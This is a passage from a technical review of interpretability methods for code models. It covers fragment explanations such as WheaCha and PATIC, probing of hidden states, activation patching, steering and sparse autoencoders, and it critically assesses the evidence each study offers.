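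| code2vec | Java-med | 17.1 | 9.9 | 51.3% | 48.7% | – |
| code2vec | Java-large | 16.2 | 9.6 | 50.2% | 49.8% | – |
| seq-GNN | Java-small | 12.3 | 6.7 | 77.6% | 21.7% | 0.7% |
| seq-GNN | Java-med | 14.8 | 6.8 | 64.4% | 33.0% | 2.7% |
| seq-GNN | Java-large | 10.0 | 5.7 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| GGNN | C# programs | 14.2 | 6.8 | 53.4% | 46.1% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | CodeSearchNet | 13.6 | 6.8 | 49.2% | 50.8% | – |

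They report that no fragment exceeded 15 tokens, although their statistics for a later check include fragments of 16 and 17 tokens. In that check, they tested every shorter fragment for 79,208 programs, which took almost three months, and found none that qualified. They had chosen programs with few tokens or small fragments to make this feasible, so the result may not hold for long methods.

A fragment is lexical if each of its statements is a single identifier. For one bubble sort, the wheat was just the variable name `swapped`. A fragment is syntactic if at least one statement is a larger expression, such as `while (!done)`. The semantic category applies only to the two graph networks, which receive data-flow links as part of their input. A fragment is semantic if it stops working without those links.

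Names alone therefore account for at least half of the fragments for every model except CodeBERT, where they account for just under half. The low semantic figures are more surprising, because the designers of the graph networks added those links to help the models use a program's meaning. CodeBERT may still use data flow despite the dash in its entry, because a Transformer could work out such relations from the tokens and this classification would not detect it.

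An experiment in the first version shows that the rest of a program can have little effect on a prediction. To predict the method name `handleMessage`, code2seq needed only the return type `void`, the parameter `message` and the identifier `what`. Wang and colleagues added a complete bubble sort to a method containing these features, and code2seq still predicted `handleMessage`.

### How much of the wheat other explainers find

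Wang and colleagues also checked whether integrated gradients, SHAP and attention rank the wheat highly. They took the highest-scoring share of each program's features and counted the programs whose wheat was entirely included:

| Model | Share of features | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 10% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 52.5% |
| code2vec | 50% | 13.9% | 6.4% | 62.5% |
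| code2vec | 90% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 69.2% |
| seq-GNN | 10% | 1.7% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| seq-GNN | 50% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 51.3% |
| seq-GNN | 90% | 25.5% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| GGNN | 10% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 38.2% |
| GGNN | 50% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 52.5% |
| GGNN | 90% | 23.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| CodeBERT | 10% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 42.0% |
| CodeBERT | 50% | 13.1% | 15.7% | 52.0% |
| CodeBERT | 90% | 29.5% | 73.6% | 63.1% |

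Integrated gradients did worse than random selection would on a seven-token fragment. A random 90% of a program's tokens would include the whole fragment nearly half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The rate for integrated gradients was only 23% to 30%, so it must often rank part of the wheat among the least important tokens.

Attention did far better than chance, which is unexpected because Rabin and colleagues found that code2vec's attention poorly matched the tokens the model needed. Part of the reason may be that code2vec assigns attention to paths between leaves of the syntax tree. A token lies on many paths, so the top tenth of the paths can cover much more than a tenth of the tokens.

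The 79,208 programs with verified fragments also came from the models code2vec, code2seq, seq-GNN and extreme summarizer. It is unclear how the figures for GGNN and CodeBERT relate to them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the other methods are not good at finding wheat, but acknowledge that this is expected because those methods define importance differently. A method with low coverage disagrees with WheaCha's definition but may still be faithful to the model. For example, SHAP should give the log message in `addItem` some credit because the model can predict the name from the message alone, whereas WheaCha gives it none.

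### Checking the fragments by retraining

HuoYan has the same weakness as other techniques that delete code, because the resulting fragments look nothing like the complete methods the models learned from. To address this, Wang and colleagues trained the models on fragments too. They generated short programs by reducing and altering training programs, and recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers to judge whether each short program fitted its original label. A program kept its label if two people agreed that it fitted, and otherwise received a new label that did not occur in the training data. The researchers added equal numbers of accepted and rejected programs to the training data, retrained the models and searched for the wheat again.

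Accuracy barely changed after retraining, and the wheat stayed the same for 92.5% to 97.3% of programs. Sivand's fragments stayed the same for only 37.8% to 46.2%.

This is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone did not create the fragments. But half of the added programs paired a fragment with its original label, so retraining directly rewarded the behaviour that the check was meant to detect. Sivand's lower figures may also arise simply because a program can have many sufficient fragments, and a slight change in the model can change which one the search finds. The comparison includes no models retrained on the original data alone, which would have shown how often fragments change without added programs.

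The people labelling the programs also had to make too many judgements to think much about most of them. The final datasets contained about 1.94 million added programs, each needing two judgements, which comes to more than 7,000 judgements per person.

### From a fragment to training programs

WheaCha's second stage ranks training programs. As the first version of the paper describes it, the procedure is:

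1. Find the wheat for the program being explained, for which the model predicts label L.
2. Find the wheat for every training program with label L.
3. Rank those training programs by the distance between their wheat and the wheat from step 1, measured on the syntax trees.

One example is a method called `reverse`, which copies an array of strings in reverse order. Under this ranking, the closest method in the training data reverses a character buffer, and both methods use an index of the form "length minus i minus 1". A baseline that compares the syntax trees of whole methods instead returned a method that reverses a linked list and doesn't use such an index.

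Wang and colleagues showed results like these to 32 data scientists at a technology company, each of whom had at least a year of Java experience and two years of developing machine learning models. Each participant saw four test methods with the five closest training methods from WheaCha, and the same four with the five closest from the baseline. They then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

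| Statement, in brief | WheaCha | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples have a similar structure to the test example | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| The explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| As a user, I gain insight into how the model works | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| As a user, I feel comfortable using the model with these explanations | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| As a designer, I find the system helpful for debugging and improving the model | 3.6 | 1.5 |

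Participants were close to neutral on the fourth statement. In interviews, those who gave it low scores said that an accurate explanation helps little if the model relies on almost random pieces of text, because they would still have to read the rest of the program to check the prediction. This complaint is about the model, and the explanation may have been useful because it revealed the problem.

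The 4.5 for accuracy is weak evidence because participants could not check which training programs had affected the model. The researchers had also told them in advance that the technique finds the programs the model learned the prediction from. Participants could judge whether two pieces of code looked alike, but the first statement already covers that.

Wang and colleagues claim that the procedure explains the "root cause" of a prediction, but they do not test this by removing the retrieved programs and retraining the model. Such a test would compare the effect of removing the closest programs with that of removing the same number of other programs with the same label.

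There is also reason to doubt the claim even before running that test, because the procedure finds the wheat in a training program by querying the finished model. It therefore measures how the model responds to that program now, not what the model learned from it. If the collection included methods the model had never seen, those with similar wheat would rank just as high as real training programs. The ranking also omits programs with other labels, even though they help determine how the model distinguishes one name from another and influence functions can score them.

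The second stage would be hard to apply to a model that writes code, because it requires a label that many training programs share, and a generated function of a hundred tokens has no such label. It also requires finding the wheat in every candidate program. At 20 seconds each, this would take about five and a half hours for 1,000 training methods with the same name, although the results could be stored and reused.

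*An Explanation Method for Models of Code*, the published version of the work, appeared at a programming conference in October 2023. According to its abstract on the SPLASH website (2023), it includes a study in which people tried to identify faulty models, such as ones trained on mislabelled data, and were far more accurate with WheaCha than with Sivand, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP. This test is more demanding than asking for opinions, because the researchers knew which models were faulty. The result supports using the fragments to find defects, but the study did not test the link to particular training programs.

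### Describing learned patterns with a grammar

While a fragment explains one prediction, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, try to describe everything a model has learned about one method name. They express the result as a context-free grammar, a set of rules for generating programs, similar to the rules that define a programming language. The paper appeared online in 2023, but its footer is dated January 2021, so it may be as old as WheaCha.

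Their tool, PATIC, starts with the training programs to which a model gives a certain name:

1. It removes statements until only those needed for the prediction remain. These are the seed.
2. It makes small edits to the seed and keeps the variants that preserve the prediction.
3. It surrounds the seeds and variants with other statements, and again keeps the programs that preserve the prediction.
4. It combines the grammar rules needed to produce all of these programs.

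One of their examples uses two training methods named `saveBitmapToFile`. Neither seed contains the call that compresses the bitmap, which a programmer would probably use to recognise the methods. For one method, code2seq needed only the header and a call that displayed the message "save to file succeeded". Assigning the message to a variable instead of passing it to a call changed the prediction, as did changing the class name `Bitmap` to `Image` in either method's header.

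In simplified form, the rules for this method's body are:

```text
body ::= statements core statements
core ::= name(name, "save to file succeeded");
       | name(name, "save to file failed");
```

The surrounding statements can be almost anything. One program that kept the name consisted mostly of unrelated code for vectors and bytes. The full grammar for `saveBitmapToFile` covers hundreds of programs, with 13 arrangements of loops and conditions. Across code2vec and code2seq, the seeds contained 18% to 24% of a method's tokens on average.

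To keep the search manageable, Wang and Wang assume another kind of monotonicity. They assume that as edits take a program further from a training example, the prediction changes at some point and never changes back. They found no violations in code2vec or code2seq but don't prove that none exist. In the `addItem` example, seq-GNN's predictions violate a similar condition. If the assumption is wrong, the grammar will miss some programs that get the same name.

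The grammar may also include programs that don't get the same prediction. PATIC runs the model on every program it builds, but the grammar's rules can be combined into programs that it never tested. For instance, the paper's grammar for `saveBitmapToFile` can join the header of one training method to the message from the other, and code2seq might not predict the same name for the result.

Wang and Wang also used the seeds to change the training data. code2seq had mistaken the method `jumpToCurrentState` for `stopAnimation` because both contained a statement setting an animation variable to null. Wang and Wang inserted such misleading seeds into methods that the model already named correctly, kept the correct names, and retrained the model on the enlarged dataset. On Java-large, code2seq's F1 rose from 58.7% to 61.1%, averaged over five training runs. Adding the same number of ordinary methods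 from GitHub instead gave 58.3%.

The gain suggests that seeds can help developers decide what to add to the training data. However, inserting any irrelevant statement might make a model rely less on isolated clues, and adding ordinary methods from GitHub doesn't control for that. A better control would insert randomly chosen statements into the same methods.

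## Reading syntax, meaning and correctness from hidden states

Sivand, WheaCha and PATIC can show that a detector's warning about `set_name` stays the same without the length check, but they can't show whether the network encoded the check. A probe tests whether the hidden states contain that information.

### How to build a probe

To build a probe for the length check, a researcher would:

1. Collect functions that call `strcpy`, some with a preceding check and some without, and label them accordingly.
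2. Run the code model on each function with its weights frozen, so that it can't adapt to the new labels, and save the hidden state at `strcpy` from one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved vector.
4. Measure its accuracy on functions kept out of its training, and repeat the procedure for other layers.

The simplest classifier is linear. For a hidden state h, it computes

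p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the sum to a probability. CodeBERT's hidden states contain 768 numbers, so this probe has only 769 parameters. It can add up evidence that the network has already laid out, but little more. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network with layers of its own. It can read information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also work out an answer that the code model never computed.

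A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with baselines. Always guessing the most common label shows how much accuracy label frequencies alone can give. A classifier trained on word counts shows how much the choice of words can give. Running the probe on a network with random weights shows how much the probe can learn from the hidden states of an untrained network.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in 2019, called a control task. In their experiments on English, they gave each word a random part of speech. If a control task for code assigned `strcpy` label 3, it would have label 3 wherever it occurred. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The measure is

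selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe reaches 88% on the real task and 60% on the control task, while an MLP reaches 91% and 85%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 28 points for the linear probe and 6 for the MLP. The MLP's extra three points on the real task are weak evidence about the code model, because the MLP is also much better at memorising.

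### The first probes of code models

*What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) compared three code models with BERT, a Transformer trained on English. It used a linear probe and 10,000 Java samples for each of four tasks. The tasks were to predict which of five ranges a method's length fell in, which of 20 types an AST node had, how many independent paths ran through a method, and whether a basic type such as `int` was misspelled.

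| Model | Length | Node type | Number of paths | Misspelled type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 76.1% | 89.9% | 42.7% | 86.9% |
| CodeBERT | 68.2% | 89.5% | 41.4% | 93.9% |
| CodeBERTa | 70.4% | 92.6% | 40.8% | 90.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.1% | 85.5% | 46.7% | 97.2% |

BERT did best on length and beat two of the three code models on node types and on paths. Karmakar and Robbes suspect this happened because the code models had learned less than expected, not because BERT was good at code. The tasks may also have required little knowledge of code. The grammatical role of a word such as `return` is largely clear from the word itself, so a probe can learn to predict it from any vectors that distinguish different words. Comparing the probes with guessing can't rule this out.

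Karmakar and Robbes call the misspelling task semantic, but a type with two letters swapped is a spelling mistake, and the code models had been trained on millions of methods in which `int` is common and `itn` is not. Still, the probe on GraphCodeBERT trained on 100 examples beat the probe on BERT trained on 10,000. This is better evidence of a real difference between the models than the final accuracies are, because a probe can learn from so few examples only if the property is easy to read from the hidden states.

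Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, used stronger baselines and tasks that depend more on context. In one task, they inserted a statement that printed a variable, and the probe had to predict whether the variable was still in scope at that point. The table gives the error rates for CodeT5, a model from Salesforce, on seven of their eight tasks.

| Property | Baseline | CodeT5 error |
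|---|---|---|
| Token's position in the AST | Most common position for that token | 1.3% |
| Variable in scope | Always "yes" | 1.4% |
| Wrong variable used | Word counts | 4.6% |
| Data-flow link between two tokens | Most common link for that pair | 16.1% |
| Name of a hidden variable | Word counts | 16.2% |
| Readable or not | Word counts | 22.1% |
| Accepted or rejected solution | Word counts | 22.8% |

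The models beat the baselines on every task, but only narrowly on the last two. BERT also did worse than the code models on everything except those two. These results differ from the earlier study's mainly because the tasks are different. Whether a variable is in scope can depend on a closing brace several lines away, which you can't tell from the variable's name. Troshin and Chirkova also found that hiding punctuation worsened the results on almost every task, often bringing a code model down to BERT's level, while hiding keywords such as `if` did little harm.

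Repeating the tests with a three-layer MLP gave similar results, except on data-flow links, where the MLP did much better than the linear probe. This is probably because the linear probe received the two tokens' vectors side by side and could only add a separate score for each, w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂, so it couldn't test whether the vectors matched. Its lower score on this task therefore doesn't mean that the code model lacked the information.

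### Recovering a syntax tree

Predicting one token's grammatical role is much easier than reconstructing the whole tree, which *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) attempts. It converts the AST into a binary tree and records, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest node that contains both.

For the expression `a + b < c`, the four heights are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The largest lies between `b` and `<`, so the first split separates `a + b` from `< c`. Within `a + b`, the larger of the two remaining heights separates `a` from `+ b`. Repeating the procedure gives the shape of the tree, which depends only on the ranking of the heights.

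The probe estimates each height from the hidden states of the two tokens:

estimated height = ‖Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ‖²

Here B projects each 768-dimensional hidden state onto a smaller space, with 128 dimensions in the main experiments. The probe also learns a vector for each node type and uses these vectors to label the branches. A predicted node counts as correct only if its type, first token and last token are all correct. The table gives F1 for each model's best layer.

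| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's embeddings only | 35.7% | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 37.1% | 36.4% | 46.9% |
| RoBERTa (English) | 68.4% | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8% | 64.6% | 78.5% |
| CodeT5 | 70.2% | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| CodeBERT | 75.1% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5% | 72.0% | 82.2% |

The random network keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the layers mix in any context. Its low scores are good evidence that the probe couldn't learn to parse by itself, and that training put information about grammar into the later layers. But they don't show that this information came from code, because RoBERTa, which was trained on English, scored closer to GraphCodeBERT than to the random network. The probe may partly be detecting a general sensitivity to punctuation and grouping that models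 can also learn from English.

Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models store syntax in a subspace of 64 to 128 dimensions, since larger projections gave worse results. But this number depends partly on the probe. The rows of B must be perpendicular unit vectors, so B can't shrink directions unrelated to syntax. With all 768 dimensions, it can only rotate the vectors, which leaves every distance unchanged. A probe that could weight directions differently might give a different estimate.

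### Why the studies disagree

CodeBERTa was the best of four models at predicting node types in Java, but the worst of the five trained models at reconstructing Python trees. GraphCodeBERT was the worst at the first task and the best at the second. The tests differ in task as well as language, since node types describe the role of a single item and trees describe how tokens group together.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, tested these two kinds of syntax separately. The paper's current version covers seven models, including StarCoder and Meta's CodeLlama. Their probe combines the hidden states for a piece of code using learned weights, then passes the result to an MLP. They measure success with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

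In the four smaller models, layers 2 to 4 gave the clearest reading of whether two tokens belonged to the same small subtree, with a correlation above 0.7. A token's role generally became easier to read in later layers. The same network can therefore look strong or weak on syntax depending on which property and layer a researcher tests.

Ma and colleagues object to probes that equate grammatical closeness with distance between vectors. In their example, the variable `a` in a condition is two steps in the AST from `b` in the same condition and four from `a` in a return statement. Yet CodeBERT's vector for it is closer to the vector for the other `a` (a distance of 66) than to the one for `b` (85). The objection is fair for raw distances, since two copies of a word naturally have similar vectors. It applies less to *AST-Probe*, which measures distance only after a learned projection that can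 discard much of the word's identity.

They also tested three relations about what a program does. Control dependence links a statement to the condition that determines whether it runs, data dependence links a value to its later uses, and control flow links each statement to the one that can run next. The models did best on control dependence and worst on control flow. For CodeBERT, the correlation exceeded 0.6 for both kinds of dependence.

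The large models had no clear advantage, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the size of their hidden states (e.g. 6,144 numbers in StarCoder). Reading direction may matter more. StarCoder and CodeLlama are decoders, which process text from left to right and can't use later tokens. CodeT5+ has both a decoder and an encoder that reads the whole input, and its performance dropped sharply where the decoder began. Troshin and Chirkova found the same pattern in CodeT5, whose error at detecting a wrong variable rose from 4.6% in the encoder to 17.6% in the decoder.

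*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reports the most negative results. It tested four small non-Transformer models that take syntax trees or control-flow graphs as input. The probe had to predict the position of every node, its children or connections, and its label. For three of the models, the probe then had to predict only whether each node had a child and what type it was.

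| Model | Position | Children or connections | Label | Has a child (simpler) | Type (simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 8.7% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 99.2% | 62.1% |
| AST-NN, Java | 8.3% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 97.5% | 61.3% |
| SummarizationTF | 13.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 61.0% |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| FuncGNN | 43.4% | 98.5% | 39.3% | – | – |

Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that none of these models can represent a language's full syntax, though some learn an abstraction of it. FuncGNN's 98.5% fits its training, because it learned to estimate how many edits separate two control-flow graphs, which requires tracking the connections within each graph.

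The low scores for AST-NN are less convincing. The position target numbers a program's statements in order, so failing to predict it is weak evidence about grammar. The three scores for C are also almost identical even though the targets are very different, which suggests a problem with the probe or the format. The high scores are weaker evidence too, because the results don't include a guessing rate for whether a node has a child.

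### Whether the model or the probe does the work

A powerful probe could predict a program's state at every step even if the model had computed none of those states. If the hidden states contained only a list of the program's commands, the probe could learn to execute the list itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed an experiment to test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

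They trained a Transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Five pairs of grids came before each program, each pair showing the world before and after the program ran. The model never saw the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

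As the model generated each command, the probe predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Jin and Rinard took the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

The usual control task can't show whether the probe was executing a list of commands. Its random labels follow no rule, so a probe would fail on them even if it could execute commands perfectly. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant. They kept the hidden states and the written programs, calculated which states the robot would have passed through under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict them. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

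In one version, they exchanged left and right turns. In the other, they reassigned all five commands.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were easier to read in every case, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the model stored only a list. At one point early in training, the model wrote the same nine `pickMarker` commands for every task, and probes scored well because there was so little to predict. The original meanings lost their advantage over the exchanged ones in that period, which supports the method because this should happen if the control works.

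The largest gaps, in the last column, have another possible cause. In the original language, two of the five commands turn the robot and two affect only markers, which the probe ignores. After the reassignment, four of the five turn the robot. If the commands are equally common, the robot's direction changes about twice as often, so the direction is harder to predict regardless of what the model represents. Exchanging left and right is the fairer comparison because it keeps the number of turns the same, and the gap for the strongest probe is then only 1.7 points.

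That gap may understate what the model represents, because a probe could get many of the exchanged states by reflecting the original ones. It may also overstate it, because a probe could use the final grids in the prompt to help locate the robot. When the program is correct, these grids agree with the original meanings but generally not with the exchanged ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hidden states match the language's real meaning better than the exchanged one, but the probe's own computation could still account for most of the 82.3%.

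Jin and Rinard also report that the hidden states contain information about commands the model has not yet written. The two-layer MLP predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with a score of 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumed the robot's state would not change. For one command ahead, the MLP did worse than the baseline, at 79.2% against 83.9%. However, the baseline used the true current state, while the MLP had to estimate it.

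### A test without a probe

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, avoided the problem by having CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT fill in a hidden token, which both models had been pre-trained to do. They hid the comparison operator in a Java condition, then rewrote the program so that its meaning stayed the same but the correct operator could change.

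A block swap can turn a function that returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise into one that returns false if `a != b` and true otherwise. An operand swap turns `a > b` into `b < a`. Ahmed and colleagues tested 1,425 block swaps and 9,126 operand swaps, and counted how often each model got both versions right.

| Model | Change | Original right | Rewritten right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
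| RoBERTa (English) | Block swap | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| CodeBERT | Block swap | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Block swap | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| RoBERTa (English) | Operand swap | 52.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| CodeBERT | Operand swap | 93.5% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Operand swap | 95.3% | 92.1% | 90.7% |

The block swap is a stronger test than the operand swap because repeating the first answer is always wrong after the blocks are swapped. Swapping the operands of `==` or `!=` leaves the correct operator unchanged, so a model can repeat its first answer for those conditions and still be right.

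*AST-Probe* found that RoBERTa's hidden states contain much of a program's grammatical structure, yet the model chose the right operator in both versions only 1.9% of the time. Information about syntax evidently isn't enough for this task.

The code models may have memorized some conditions from training. Ahmed and colleagues searched the training corpus and found neither version of the condition for 55% of the block swaps. GraphCodeBERT, the model they examined most closely, got both versions right in 53% of these cases, compared with 85% when both versions were in the corpus. Familiarity helped, but it can't explain all the correct answers. Renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on lowered the share with both right only from 65.2% to 64.6%. Moving the condition into a separate variable lowered it to 52.5%.

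Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models represent what code computes, but many of the results would also fit a narrower explanation, that the models have learned which operators tend to precede which code. For example, code often creates `x` after testing whether it equals null, and usually uses `x` after testing whether it doesn't. A model that has learned such associations can choose the right operator from the next few lines without representing the rest of the function. Given only the 50 tokens after the operator, GraphCodeBERT got 82% of the original conditions right.

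### Correct and incorrect programs

Correctness is harder to probe for than syntax because it depends on what the program was supposed to do. Troshin and Chirkova made an early attempt in their last task, using 934 Python submissions to one problem on the competition site Codeforces, which had accepted 550 of them and rejected 384. Always predicting "accepted" would give an error of 41%. A probe on CodeT5's hidden states lowered this to 22.8%, but a probe on BERT and a classifier that counted words did nearly as well, so the hidden states added little information about correctness beyond the programs' vocabulary.

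Using one problem at least kept the comparison fair. In a collection of many problems, a probe could score well by recognising the easy ones, which have more correct solutions. One remedy is to pair a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and average the differences between their hidden states:

v = average of (h_correct − h_incorrect)

The score v · h then ranks new solutions without running any tests. Subtracting within pairs removes the effect of problem difficulty, but not the effect of differences in length or style between good and bad solutions. The 2025 work on code correctness looks for a similar signal among the features learned by sparse autoencoders.

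Predicting success before the model has written anything is even riskier, because the probe has only the prompt's hidden states, and longer prompts may describe harder tasks. Karmakar and Robbes's linear probes identified a method's length range with 68% to 76% accuracy, so a probe for correctness could easily be detecting length instead. A researcher could rule this out by comparing the probe with a classifier given only the prompt's length, or by testing it on prompts of equal length.

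### Information that a model may not use

Fine-tuning can make a property harder to read from a pre-trained model. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART, another pre-trained code model, separately on five tasks and probed each version. Training to translate Python to Java left the probe results almost unchanged. Training for defect prediction and clone detection, which require only a yes-or-no answer, reduced probe performance the most. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that these versions may rely on spurious features. Even if they don't, probing the original CodeBERT is no substitute for probing the detector that flagged `set_name`.

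A model can also do well on a task without encoding information that a probe can find. CodeSumDRL performed well on summarisation benchmarks even though Majdinasab and colleagues could recover little syntax from it. Ma and colleagues likewise caution that how easily a probe can read a property isn't directly related to how well the model performs its task.

For `set_name`, a researcher could probe the fine-tuned detector on guarded and unguarded copies of many functions, then compare the probe's results with the detector's warnings on the same copies. If the probe distinguishes the copies but the detector gives both a probability of 0.9, information about the guard reaches the probed layer but doesn't affect the output. If the probabilities differ, the guard does affect the output, but the later layers may use a different part of the hidden state from the one the probe reads.

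## Changing hidden states to test what causes the output

Suppose the hidden state the probe reads at `strcpy` contains only two numbers. The first, a, is 1 when the function calls `strcpy`. The second, c, is 1 when a length check comes before the call. Suppose also that the later layers compute the probability of a vulnerability as 0.9a. The probe can read c perfectly, but when a is 1, changing c from 1 to 0 leaves the probability at 0.9. To discover this, a researcher has to change c and run the later layers.

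Three common interventions take about one line of code each. Here `h` holds the hidden states that a model computes for one program, and `other_h` holds those for another program:

```python
h[layer, token, i] = 0                     # ablation
h[layer, token] = other_h[layer, token]    # activation patching
h[layer, token] += strength * direction    # steering
```

Ablation switches off part of the network, such as a single number, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Setting a neuron to zero can be misleading if its activation is always between 4 and 6, since the later layers then receive a value that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore often replace the activation with its average over many programs.

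### Patching when a comment contradicts the code

Activation patching copies a hidden state from a model's run on one program into its run on another. The two programs should differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions correspond. For `set_name`, changing `>=` to `<` gives such a pair. The altered function copies only the strings that don't fit. If copying the hidden state at `strcpy` from the altered function's run into the original's raises the model's predicted probability of a vulnerability, that state can carry information about the check to the output.

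Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study what happens when a comment or name disagrees with the code. This function is modelled on one of their examples:

```python
# returns whether n is odd
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

In one example, `compute(4)` returns `True`, but the comment suggests `False`. Researchers wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets: one consistent, one with a changed comment or name, and one with changed code. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the output. Conflicts lowered the share of correct answers by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading cue. The drop is probably larger than ordinary code would produce, because the researchers kept only pairs that caused a conflict for at least one of the models.

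To measure a patch, they compared the model's scores for the two candidate answers. Let m be the score for `True` minus the score for `False`. The recovery is

recovery = (m after patching − m before) / (m in the other run − m before)

If m is −1 before patching, +3 in the other run and +1 after patching, the recovery is 2/4, or 0.5.

Median recovery was about 1 at the changed word, where it peaked around layer 2, and about 1 at the last token, where it peaked around layers 23 to 26. Both results are expected, because the two runs differ only at the changed word before the first layer, so copying its vector there reproduces the other run exactly, and after the last layer the model predicts from the final token's vector alone. Patching is more informative about the route between these two positions. The median run had one intermediate token with a recovery of at least 0.3, and recovery at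 these tokens peaked around layers 10 and 11. In the odd-even example this token was the `0` in the code, so information from the cue had reached the part of the program it contradicted.

The models also wrote worse unit tests for the conflicting snippets. Some of these tests used inputs for which the comment and the code agree, so the tests pass without exposing the conflict.

### Steering type predictions

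Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, applied it to StarCoderBase models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which had to fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript. In simplified form, one of their examples is:

```python
def __init__(self, config: ____):
    producer_config = get_producer_config(config)
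```

The smaller model correctly predicted `dict`. When they renamed `config` to `__tmp0` throughout, it predicted `Repository`, although the program worked exactly as before. They collected many such pairs from real code by renaming variables, renaming types or removing other annotations until the model made a mistake. For each layer they calculated

v = average of (h_original − h_edited)

using the hidden states at the last token before the prediction. They then added v to the hidden states for edited programs that had not contributed to the average. The table gives the share of mistakes this corrected in the smaller model, compared with adding a random vector.

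| Edit | Python: steering | Python: random | TypeScript: steering | TypeScript: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

Steering works very well on mistakes caused by renamed types. A vector calculated from TypeScript corrected 85% of these mistakes in Python. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a mechanism for predicting types that works across both languages, and that the edits to the code merely stop the model from using it.

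The transfer between languages is good evidence that v isn't tied to Python syntax or to one type, such as `str`. The edits replace meaningful names with artificial ones such as `Type0`, though, so v may partly cancel the effect of seeing an artificial name. That would work in both languages without any shared method of inferring types. For renamed variables, as in the example, steering beats the random vector by only 7 points in Python and 3 in TypeScript.

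The test sets contained only programs the model had got wrong, so accuracy before steering was zero. The results therefore don't show how many correct predictions the same vector would make wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and correct code

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its ablation hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of activations a(x), most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

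‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero activations)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned three directions: "calls `strcpy`" at (1, 0), "checks a length" at (0, 1) and "guarded copy" at (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state for `set_name` is (3, 4). This equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two features, and also 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one. Both reconstruct the hidden state exactly, but the second term is smaller for "guarded copy" alone. The "checks a length" feature then stays at zero even though the function checks a length.

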